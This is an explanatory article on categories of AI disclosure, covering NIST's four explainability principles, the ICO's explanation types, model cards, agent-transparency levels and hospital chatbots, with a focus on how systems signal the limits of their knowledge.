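# Categories of disclosure for AI systems, including the limits of what a system knows

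## Who discloses what about an AI system, and to whom

Disclosure about an AI system is the information that the people who build or run it give to others, such as what the system is for, how often it fails and why it gave a particular answer. Companies publish some of this voluntarily and some because a law requires it. Since the late 2010s, researchers, standards bodies and governments have drawn up disclosure schemes, which list the categories of information that should accompany a system. The schemes differ, partly because their writers had different readers in mind.

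### One chatbot and the people around it

Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, has added an AI assistant to the website where patients write to their doctors. The assistant asks a patient a few follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message, which the patient can edit or ignore. It runs on an OpenAI language model, which the hospital accesses through Microsoft's cloud service. The hospital also sends the model its triage protocols with every question. These protocols are the rules for deciding how urgently someone needs care.

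OpenAI is the model's developer. Vanderbilt is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it is also the developer of the finished system because it assembled the assistant around the model. The EU AI Act does not govern a hospital in Tennessee, but its terms fit this case. Under *Article 3*, a developer is a "provider", and one that integrates a model, often another company's, into its own system is a "downstream provider". The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a patient at home is not a deployer. A user is someone who reads or acts on the system's output, which includes both the patient and the nurse who opens the message. The person affected may be someone else, such as a child whose parent is typing. A regulator is the public authority that checks on the organisations involved.

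Facts about a model may not be true of a system that contains it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Even if OpenAI published an excellent account of its model's medical test scores, Vanderbilt would still not know how the model behaves when given Vanderbilt's protocols. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that some readers, such as investors, want to know about the company rather than the model or the system.

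The information each party needs depends on what it has to decide. A deployer, such as a hospital deciding whether to switch on a chatbot, needs the test conditions as much as the score. In April 2026, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut switched on PatientGPT, a chatbot from the company K Health that does riskier work than Vanderbilt's. *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (American Hospital Association, 2026) lists interpreting lab results and flagging possible drug interactions among its tasks. *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) reports that PatientGPT also asks patients about symptoms and directs them to an emergency room, urgent care or a doctor. Testers who deliberately tried to provoke errors found that it failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, sometimes by treating urgent symptoms as less urgent than they were. Palmer notes that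 this figure is hard to interpret because the study did not specify what the high-risk scenarios were.

Hartford then ran a pilot of 400 real conversations and found no apparent safety problems. At the 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a true problem rate as high as about 0.75%, and Hartford was about to offer the chatbot to tens of thousands of patients.

A patient has little use for any of this, because they have to decide whether to act on one answer or phone somebody. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers, and asked them to pick the three kinds of information they would find most useful in a given situation. Among the ordinary users, 12% picked limits on what the system should be used for when the task was low-stakes, compared with 44% when the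 question was about health.

Someone affected by a chatbot they never used would first need to know that it was involved, and then where to report harm. Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, raised the second point about Hartford's launch when she asked Palmer what happens to a patient if the chatbot underrates urgent symptoms and no reviewer flags the case. Regulators want to establish whether a system meets stated requirements, and developers want information that helps them find faults, according to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers depend on others for some of that information. Vanderbilt says that OpenAI retains none of its patients' information, so OpenAI would probably learn of a bad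 answer only if the hospital reported it.

### Output, process and explanation

Phillips and colleagues define an output as the outcome of a system's task, or the action it takes. For a loan system the output is "approved" or "denied", and for PatientGPT it might be the advice to go to urgent care. The process is the procedures, design and workflow behind the output, including documentation and information about the data. An explanation is evidence, support or reasoning related to either the output or the process. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers both a sentence of reasons and a long manual, and it doesn't require an explanation to be true.

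System-level disclosure describes the model or system as a whole. The standard example is the model card, a short structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Output-level disclosure comes with one particular answer and might give its sources or the reason for a refusal. In a simple formula for scoring loan applications, the weights given to income, debt and other factors explain the whole system, and the same weights applied to one applicant's numbers explain that applicant's result. Large language models have no such formula that a person could read, so the two kinds of disclosure usually have to come from different sources.

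Disclosures also differ in timing. Developers write a model card before anyone uses the system, whereas a running system can base a statement on what the user has just entered. It can also give general information about itself, as when a chatbot opens with a notice that it gives no medical advice. A document can warn that blurry photographs cause errors, but only a running system can detect that a particular photograph is blurry. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that replies that it has found a bird but cannot identify it because the image is too poor. They use the term "knowledge limits" for the conditions under which a system was not designed to work or its answers are not reliable.

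Disclosure also depends on people knowing that the documents exist. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 32% of ordinary users knew about model cards, compared with 76% of builders.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of each word from the words before it. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly with examples of good answers and partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, fragments of words), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many current models use the same procedure to write out intermediate steps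 before the answer. This process does not require looking up facts, although developers often add a web search or, as Vanderbilt did, a set of documents.

The result can be fluent and wrong. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model could format the dates correctly because training text repeats that format often, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned.

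Kalai and colleagues make the argument exact by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones when half are of each kind. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at that threshold. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is usually small after pre-training. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays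 wrong at the end of pre-training. These results don't depend on the model producing one word at a time, so it is a mistake to blame the errors on the model being "just autocomplete".

Post-training could teach a model to say that it does not know, and to some extent it does, but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from abstaining (declining to answer), so developers who tune their models to such tests are training them to guess. Human raters also discourage admissions of uncertainty, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a tendency that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists among the causes of overconfidence.

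How far developers can prevent hallucination depends partly on how it is defined. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this result as a reason to manage and disclose errors rather than hope to eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The two results seem compatible, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as hallucination, including a refusal, while Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods. The proof rules out a model that answers everything correctly, but not one that abstains when it would otherwise be wrong.

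A system that does not abstain can state its confidence, either as a number ("80%") or in words ("I'm fairly sure"). The statement is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. Research by Kadavath and colleagues, also cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so these models do contain usable information about their uncertainty. That information may not reach the user, because a chatbot's claim to be sure is normally generated like the rest of its text and shaped by the same training that favours confident answers.

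A training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing, is simpler to state. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and warns that the company's models may lack information about later events. Anthropic's technical documentation distinguishes the training-data cutoff from a "reliable-knowledge" cutoff for each model. The distinction is useful because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly. A patient cannot learn from either date whether the guidance on a particular drug has changed since.

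### Why schemes divide disclosure into categories

Suppose a hospital chatbot sends a patient to urgent care and says the reason is a blood thinner listed in the patient's record. In fact, the medication played no part, and a fixed flowchart triggered the referral when the patient mentioned chest pain. The advice may well be right, but the explanation, though clear, is false. A patient who believed it might call the pharmacist about the drug and stop worrying about the chest pain.

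The chatbot would pass a scheme that required only an explanation. Phillips and colleagues therefore set separate requirements that a system give an explanation, that the intended reader can understand it, and that it be accurate. They also distinguish these from whether the decision was correct. A full record of the model's calculations would be accurate but useless to the patient. An accurate explanation may also fail to show that a system has reached the limits of its knowledge. A bird classifier might accurately report which shapes led it to label a photograph of an apple as a robin, when it should have answered that the picture contained no bird.

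Each category raises two questions. The first is whether developers and deployers should disclose it, and to whom. The second is whether disclosing it helps people make better decisions, which it may not do even when it should be disclosed. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's house-price estimates better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing more overloaded them. Asking people what they want to know doesn't settle what would help them either. Smith and colleagues had three groups rate the importance of 13 kinds of information from 1 to 5, and the lowest average rating from any group was 3.97. Ratings this high suggest that people want nearly all of the information, but they don't show which piece would have changed what a patient did.

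## The four principles of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology

NIST, the US government's measurement institute, expected that engineers would one day have to measure explainability. Phillips and colleagues published their report, NISTIR 8312, in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared. They had in mind systems that evaluate loan applications, compare faces or contribute to a diagnosis. The report has no legal force. It was meant to divide a good explanation into parts so that researchers could develop a test for each one.

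### What each principle requires

The four principles are:

- *Explanation*: the system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes".
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works, or both.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system works only under the conditions its developers designed it for, and only when it has "sufficient confidence in its output".

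The explanation principle requires only that a system supply some evidence, even if it is wrong or unintelligible. The other three principles apply only when there is an explanation to judge. Phillips and colleagues describe these three as the fundamental properties of an explanation, although the knowledge limits principle fits that description poorly.

NIST uses its bird classifier only to illustrate knowledge limits, but the example can illustrate all four principles. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph a cardinal. It would satisfy the explanation principle by adding that the bird resembles the cardinals in its training photographs, by printing ten thousand internal numbers, or even by giving a reason that had nothing to do with the result. The meaningful principle rules out the printout if the audience is a birdwatcher, though perhaps not if it is an engineer looking for a fault.

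The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, sent NIST an example that shows why explanation accuracy needs its own principle. Suppose a classifier is trained on low-resolution summer pictures of cardinals and sharper winter pictures of a similar species. It may then mistake a cardinal in a winter setting for the other species. If it says it based its answer on the shape of the beak, a birdwatcher will understand the explanation, but the explanation will be false. An accurate explanation would mention the snow or the sharpness of the picture, although the label would still be wrong.

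Phillips and colleagues describe two ways a system can exceed its knowledge limits, using the example of a classifier that identifies bird species. First, the input may be outside the system's domain. If the classifier is given a photograph of an apple, it can reply that it found no bird, which they count as both an answer and an explanation. Second, the input may be within the domain, but the system may not be confident enough in its answer. If a photograph of a bird is blurred, the classifier's confidence in the most likely species may fall below an internal threshold.

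These two cases need different methods. Checking the classifier's probabilities can catch the blurred bird. If two species get about 50% each, the classifier should not choose between them. The apple is harder to catch because a typical classifier divides 100% of its probability among the categories it was trained on. If those are all birds, it has to classify the apple as a bird, and it may give one species a very high probability. The Future of Life Institute called this an unreliable "closed-world assumption". It argued that a probability alone should not satisfy the principle, since a single number blends several kinds of uncertainty. The blurred bird may resemble two species in the training data, whereas the apple is unlike anything in it.

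### From the draft to the final text

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) set out an earlier version of the principles in August 2020, and NIST took comments until mid-October. NIST lists 54 submissions from technology companies, banks, insurers, campaign groups and individuals. It reworded several of the disputed phrases in the final report.

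The draft required evidence or reasons for "all outputs". ITI (2020), a trade association for technology companies, objected to what it saw as the premise that every AI system must be explainable. It gave the examples of keyboard autocorrect and an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait, but agreed that a medical diagnosis or a mortgage decision was different. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues accept that some systems need no explanations and apply the principles only to those "intended or required to be explainable". They also replace "all outputs" with "outputs and/or processes". This second change goes further than ITI's examples justified, because a bank could now satisfy the explanation principle by publishing a description of how its loan model works, without giving rejected applicants a reason.

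The draft also called for explanations that "individual users" could understand. ITI complained that the draft used "humans", "users" and "consumers" interchangeably. Microsoft (2020) asked whether the user was the person making a decision with the system's help or the person affected by it. The final wording, "intended consumer(s)", means whoever receives the explanation. This is more consistent, but it lets the developer choose the audience. A lender that writes its explanations for its own compliance staff would meet the meaningful principle even if no applicant could understand them.

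The revision of knowledge limits went the other way. In the draft, a system was to operate only under the conditions its developers designed it for *or* when it reached sufficient confidence. The final text has *and*. Read literally, the two versions give different results for the bird classifier:

| Photograph | Within designed conditions? | Sufficient confidence? | Draft ("or") | Final text ("and") |
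| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear picture of a bird | Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Blurred bird | Yes | No | Answer | Decline |
| Apple that the classifier confidently takes for a robin | No | Yes | Answer | Decline |
| Apple that it cannot match to any species | No | No | Decline | Decline |

The draft's definition therefore allowed the classifier to label a blurred bird, and to label an apple as long as it was confident. The final definition allows neither, so it now matches the examples.

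Phillips and colleagues also widened the definition of an output. The draft had defined an output as the result of a query to an AI system. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, does not produce a single result. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, made a similar objection about self-driving cars. The final definition covers actions and gives a car's navigation as an example.

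The draft sorted explanations into five categories according to whether they served users, society, regulators, developers or owners. IEEE (2020), the professional association for engineers, criticized these categories as circular, overlapping and incomplete, and proposed five others that resemble the types in ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), a British guide. Phillips and colleagues dropped their categories and described the purposes and styles of explanations instead. They did not update the abstract to match, so the final report's abstract still mentions both "individual users" and five categories.

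The critics disagreed about what the principles were for. IEEE had expected guidance on using them to measure and evaluate explanations. ITI wanted NIST to state that nobody should yet base tests or certificates on them, because they were not quantifiable and a certificate might create misplaced confidence in a product. It also asked NIST to call them "attributes", a less final word than "principles". Microsoft thought universal metrics were impractical because situations and audiences vary so much. Phillips and colleagues kept the word "principles" and reviewed how researchers had measured some of them, but set no pass mark. When the draft came out, Phillips said in a NIST news release that he didn't think anyone yet knew the right benchmarks for explainability.

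Other objections concerned trust. Phillips and colleagues count increased trust among the benefits of explanations. Haga and Vickers replied that trust is undesirable when a system is inaccurate or unreliable, and that an accurate explanation of a bad model could make people overconfident in it. IEEE wanted the stated goal to be trust that matches how well the system works, and advised designers to plan how a system would warn people not to trust it. In *Comments to NIST on Explainable AI* (2020), the Center for Data Innovation doubted that explanations mattered so much, because a system's accuracy and reliability probably do more for users' trust, and buyers generally care more about price and quality. The final report still presents greater trust as a benefit without saying that this depends on whether the system deserves it. This is a weakness, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong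 answer does more harm than an unconvincing one.

### Accuracy, intelligibility and trade secrets

Making an explanation more accurate can make it harder to understand. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends and parents. They conclude that measures of explanation accuracy should allow for the level of detail the audience needs.

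This flexibility makes it harder to distinguish simplified explanations from false ones. The US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but nothing in it is false. Phillips and colleagues note that some measures would give it a low score for accuracy, but they consider the brevity appropriate because many people have to understand the alert and act quickly. The bird classifier's remark about the beak is just as short, but it gives a reason that played no part in the result. A measure that tolerates omissions must still penalize invented reasons, and the report gives no rule for telling the two apart. It quotes the researcher Adrian Weller, who asks that explanations convey a true understanding "without hiding important details" and admits that this is hard to define precisely.

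One way to avoid the conflict is to use a model simple enough for people to read. Phillips and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should use such a model for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate as an unreadable one. They also cite researchers who believe that readable models are generally somewhat less accurate. Even a simple kind of model can be too large to follow. A regression, for example, is a formula that adds up weighted factors, and Haga and Vickers asked what use a perfectly accurate account of one would be if it contained thousands of factors.

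Developers of models that nobody can read have to choose how to present an explanation. Phillips and colleagues describe three elements of style, including level of detail and format. The level of detail ranges from a one-line alert, such as a notice that a computer has slowed down because it overheated, to a long report. The format may be a chart, text, speech, or a siren or light that alerts people who weren't expecting an explanation.

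The remaining element is interaction. A declarative explanation answers a fixed question, like a model card or the reason a loan system prints with every decision. In a one-way interaction, the person can choose the question, for example by selecting which factors to plot on a graph. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the person questions. Phillips and colleagues knew of no two-way explanations in 2021, but chatbots have since made them common. When a patient asks why a chatbot recommended urgent care, the chatbot may ask which symptom worries them most. A fluent conversation like this may satisfy the meaningful principle without being accurate.

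Explanations can also expose trade secrets. A single one may reveal little, but Phillips and colleagues warn that someone could combine several. Take a lender that uses the formula

score = a + (b × income) + (c × debt)

and keeps the values of a, b and c secret. An applicant who learns their exact score has one equation with three unknowns. Three applicants with suitably different finances have three equations, and if they compare notes they can usually work out the whole formula. Modern models have far more adjustable numbers than this, but a competitor can also ask far more questions. Phillips and colleagues ask how many explanations a user would need before understanding the system, and leave the question open.

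Counterfactual explanations offer some protection against revealing how a model works. They state the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "with $2,000 less debt, your application would have succeeded", which gives the applicant true and useful information. Explanations of knowledge limits carry a separate risk, because anyone who collects a system's refusals can start to work out where its developers lacked good data.

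### Do people meet the same standard?

Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how well people explain their own decisions and concluded that people meet the four principles only to a limited degree. People readily give reasons, but the reasons are often wrong. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants misremember what they chose and then justify a choice they never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to identify someone. Some evidence suggests that people decide first and find reasons afterwards.

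Expertise can make this worse, since a practised skill becomes automatic and harder to put into words. Having to state a judgement can even impair it. For example, people are generally bad at detecting lies when they must say outright whether someone is lying, but they can do better on tasks that draw out the judgement indirectly. The review also considers whether audiences understand human explanations, citing research that found most of the ways forensic scientists presented evidence to juries were misleading or easy to confuse.

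The findings on knowledge limits are more mixed. Most people misjudge their ability relative to others, and experts also tend to predict their own accuracy poorly. People do better when they assess a single decision. They often know they have made an error before being told, and an eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if neither interrogation nor a long delay has contaminated the memory. If the same is true of an AI system, a good result on a test of its confidence in single answers would not show that its general statements about its abilities were reliable.

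Commenters on the draft disagreed about this part of the report. Microsoft found the comparison with people informative. IEEE called the choice of literature unrepresentative because it ignored evidence from legal practice and research on expert decision-making that people can explain their decisions accurately in some settings. It asked NIST to rewrite or remove the section. Haga and Vickers also preferred to cut it, but suggested that if NIST kept it, a better comparison would be with people trained to explain complicated subjects, such as teachers and journalists. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance as good enough for a machine, and proposed wording to rule this out. Phillips and colleagues kept the comparison and left out the proposed wording, but added that opinions differ on whether machines should merely match people or do much better.

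A good reason to ask more of machines than of people is that researchers can check machines' explanations more easily. They can edit the snow out of a photograph, run the bird classifier again and see whether the label changes, but they can't rerun a juror's decision with one piece of evidence removed.

### Putting knowledge limits into practice

A developer can try to meet the other principles by adding or improving an explanation. The knowledge limits principle also restricts what the system does, because the system sometimes has to withhold an answer. The report is inconsistent on this point, since it defines the principle by when a system operates, but according to its fuller discussion, systems should identify and declare the cases they cannot handle. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a digital-rights group, supported the draft on the understanding that an explanation should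 tell people whether an input or output falls within the system's competence.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital chatbot about a drug that regulators approved after the chatbot's training cutoff. If the chatbot guessed and added a warning, it would declare its limit but not observe it, whereas if it returned a blank screen, it would observe the limit but tell the patient nothing. The bird classifier does both when it declines to name a species and explains why. Its replies are a better guide to what Phillips and colleagues wanted than either statement of the principle.

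Phillips and colleagues accept that some systems may need no explanation, and they apply all their principles, including knowledge limits, only to systems that are supposed to be explainable. A system exempt from giving explanations is therefore also exempt from recognising its limits. A machine that sorts letters, for example, does not need to explain its decisions, but it should still set aside an address that it cannot read. They could have closed this gap by making knowledge limits a separate requirement.

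Nor does the report say how much confidence is "sufficient". No single figure would suit every use. Suppose that a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs *c* points, while declining to answer scores zero. A system with probability *p* of being right gains on average from answering only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the system needs to be more than 90% sure. A hobby app for birdwatchers and a hospital chatbot should have different thresholds. NIST could still have asked developers to choose a threshold, justify it and publish it. As the principle stands, a developer could set the threshold at 1% and claim to comply. The calculation assumes that the system is calibrated. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), of the AI company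 Truera, told NIST that calibration was worth mentioning in connection with knowledge limits, but the final definition doesn't mention it.

The phrase "conditions for which it was designed" is clearest for a system with a narrow job. The developer of a bird classifier can list the species it covers. A general-purpose chatbot accepts questions on any subject, and its developer may well say that it was designed for all of them. Di Maio (2020) told NIST in *Feedback Notes for NIST on Explainability* that it needed to distinguish closed systems from open ones, particularly for this principle. The final report doesn't make the distinction. For a chatbot, then, the principle depends almost entirely on the confidence condition, which has no threshold.

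Some failures fit neither of the situations that Phillips and colleagues describe. The cardinal in the snow is a bird, and the picture is sharp, but the classifier may be highly confident in the wrong species. The tests for the apple and the blurred bird could both miss this error. Datta and colleagues raised the same problem for people, arguing that a model trained on a great deal of data can reproduce human prejudices with confidence, and they wanted bias to count as a knowledge limit. Haga and Vickers noticed that the draft cited no research for dividing knowledge limits into two kinds, and the final text cites none either. They also asked whether a system should tell users when an output is an outlier, or when the model's assumptions no longer hold. NIST answered neither question.

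The most serious omission in NIST's 2021 report is that it gives developers no way to test whether a system recognises the limits of its knowledge. Phillips and colleagues review a range of methods for testing explanation accuracy, such as deleting the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the classifier's score falls. They review none for knowledge limits, writing that they know of only limited work on developing and evaluating these and therefore do not discuss it. The Future of Life Institute, which thought knowledge limits perhaps the most important principle in the draft, had already told them that much of the relevant research existed under other names, such as the measurement of uncertainty and "out-of-distribution detection", which means recognising inputs that differ from the training data. Researchers have since built many tests of whether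 systems recognise the limits of their knowledge.

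## Other disclosure schemes and how they differ

NIST's principles set conditions for a good explanation but don't specify what it should contain. Other schemes list the contents, each for a particular kind of reader: someone whose application a bank has refused, a company choosing a model, a soldier supervising a robot, or people who build on and use language models.

### Six types of explanation for people affected by a decision

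The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote a guide in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI. The guide is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about individuals, or to help staff make them. It has one part for compliance teams, one for technical teams and one for senior managers. The guide has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, so it may change.

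The core of the guide is a list of six types of explanation, which ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes in detail:

- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- *Responsibility*: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- *Data*: what information the organisation used in this decision, and what data it used to train and test the model.
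- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- *Safety and performance*: how the organisation made the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- *Impact*: how the decision may affect the person, and how the system may affect society.

Each type has a process-based part and an outcome-based part. For fairness, the process-based part might describe the tests for bias that a bank ran before it used its model. The outcome-based part might show one applicant whether somebody with the same finances but a different ethnicity would have got the same result. The division works less well for responsibility, which the ICO concedes is strictly a matter of process. The ICO still adds practical details for the individual, such as how long a human review takes and what the reviewer will consider.

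Process-based explanations resemble system-level disclosure, but they are also meant to show that the organisation behaved responsibly. This can make them less informative, because an account of careful procedures may reassure an applicant without helping them judge whether the decision was right. The ICO names reassurance as a purpose of three of its six types of explanation.

An organisation can choose which of the six explanations to give each person, depending on the decision, the setting and the person's knowledge. An impact explanation often works best before the decision, when people can still choose whether to take part.

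None of the guide's six types is about knowledge limits. The closest is safety and performance, under which organisations should show the uncertainty of a result, for example with error bars. The guide also recommends that staff understand a system's limitations, but it lists this under fairness. It never tells organisations to make a system decline a case.

ICO also accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, and this is a bigger difficulty than it sounds. Suppose a model is right about 95% of applicants in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and about 45% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

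(0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 45%) = 90%

The bank could truthfully quote 90% to an applicant for whom tossing a coin would have been more reliable.

### The model card

The main idea behind the model card is to break results down by group, which exposes this kind of failure. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release. One case they had in mind was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Any documents that came with such models gave little warning of errors like this, and people discovered them only once the systems were in use.

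A card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer writes | The smile detector's card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type, and where to send questions | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotions |
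| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but not tested |
| Metrics | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise a minimum | Another part of CelebA |
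| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age and gender, separately and together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

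Combinations of groups matter because a model can do well on each group separately and still fail people who belong to two of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people, but overlooked that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories.

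A card needs more than one error rate, as the smile detector illustrates. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Its false negative rate, the share of real smiles that it misses, was higher for men as a whole. Which of these matters depends on the use. Missing some smiles is acceptable in an app that collects cheerful holiday photographs, but not in a system that marks down shop assistants for not smiling.

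A card also goes out of date. The other sample card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and by version 5 its developers had made the results much more even. A moderator who relied on the wrong version's card would either distrust the improved model or, worse, trust the flawed one.

In a model card, the developer records the limits of what a model knows in advance. Mitchell and colleagues compare the list of out-of-scope uses to the warning labels on food and toys, and give the example of a classifier meant only for black-and-white images. A user can still submit a colour photograph, and the classifier will probably return an answer. The factors section is valuable because the developer has to list both the factors that probably affect performance and the factors it tested. Factors that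 appear only in the first list are those the developer knows it has not checked.

Model cards have weaknesses that their inventors acknowledged. Developers may withhold proprietary training methods and give only basic facts about training data. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and that cards were unlikely to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term, so they also recommended outside audits. Their hope that affected people would use cards to pursue remedies seems optimistic, since a card contains nothing about any particular decision. A later proposal, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), would reorganise the ethics section around trustworthiness and risk management.

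### Three levels for supervising an agent

A person supervising a robot has to decide within seconds whether to step in, and can't consult a two-page document. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, worked out what such a person needs to see. They started from a theory of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides it into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has a level of information to support each of these:

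1. the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes
2. its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account
3. the results it predicts, its chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are.

One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and carries their supplies. At level 1, its display might show that the robot is heading for a meeting point by the northern path. At level 2, the display would also show that the robot chose this path to save time, and at level 3, that it expects to arrive in twelve minutes with a third of its battery left.

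Although the levels are numbered, an operator can use one without the others. In an emergency, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough, and the reasoning would only slow the operator down. In a later article, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), Chen and other researchers call the levels independent and extend the model to two-way communication. The robot also displays its estimate of what the soldiers are doing, so they can spot a mistake. If it lists the three constraints it used to plan a route, an operator who knows from an intelligence report that one no longer applies can tell it to plan again.

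Much of this information can be shown without text. Chen and colleagues describe a map of unmanned vehicles on which a larger icon means the vehicle would arrive sooner and a more solid icon means it is better equipped for the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

The SAT model has a clearer aim for trust than NIST's report does. Chen and colleagues want appropriate reliance, meaning operators accept an agent's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They do not expect transparency to increase trust in general, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Researchers have since run tests with volunteers on displays based on the model's three levels.

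In this model, the agent discloses the limits of its knowledge as it operates. Level 3 includes the agent's uncertainty about its own predictions. Chen and colleagues also want the robot to notify its operator when it lacks information it needs, such as where it could shelter from enemy fire. A model card could include a general warning that the robot struggles in unfamiliar terrain, but not a notice that it has no data on the next valley.

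One problem with live statements of uncertainty is that their wording affects how people interpret them. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks fivefold. People also tend to take bigger risks when they see a choice in terms of losses, so Chen and colleagues suggest that military displays show a mission's chance of success rather than its chance of failure. Both figures contain the same information, so the display's designer can influence the operator's decision without writing anything false.

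*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) proposes a broader scheme for agents. It adds two dimensions to the level of transparency: how abstractly an agent describes its task, and the medium it uses. For instance, a hospital delivery robot could announce that it is taking medicine to ward 6 or only that it is about to turn left, using speech or a light for either message. People who know a task well can often infer an agent's intentions from its movements, so they need to be told less.

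### Four approaches for language models

Unlike army robots and smile detectors, large language models are not limited to narrow jobs. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) of Microsoft Research asked which existing methods of disclosure would still work for these models. They reviewed four: model reporting, publishing evaluation results, providing explanations and communicating uncertainty. Some of these help people understand what a model can do, and others help them understand how it works.

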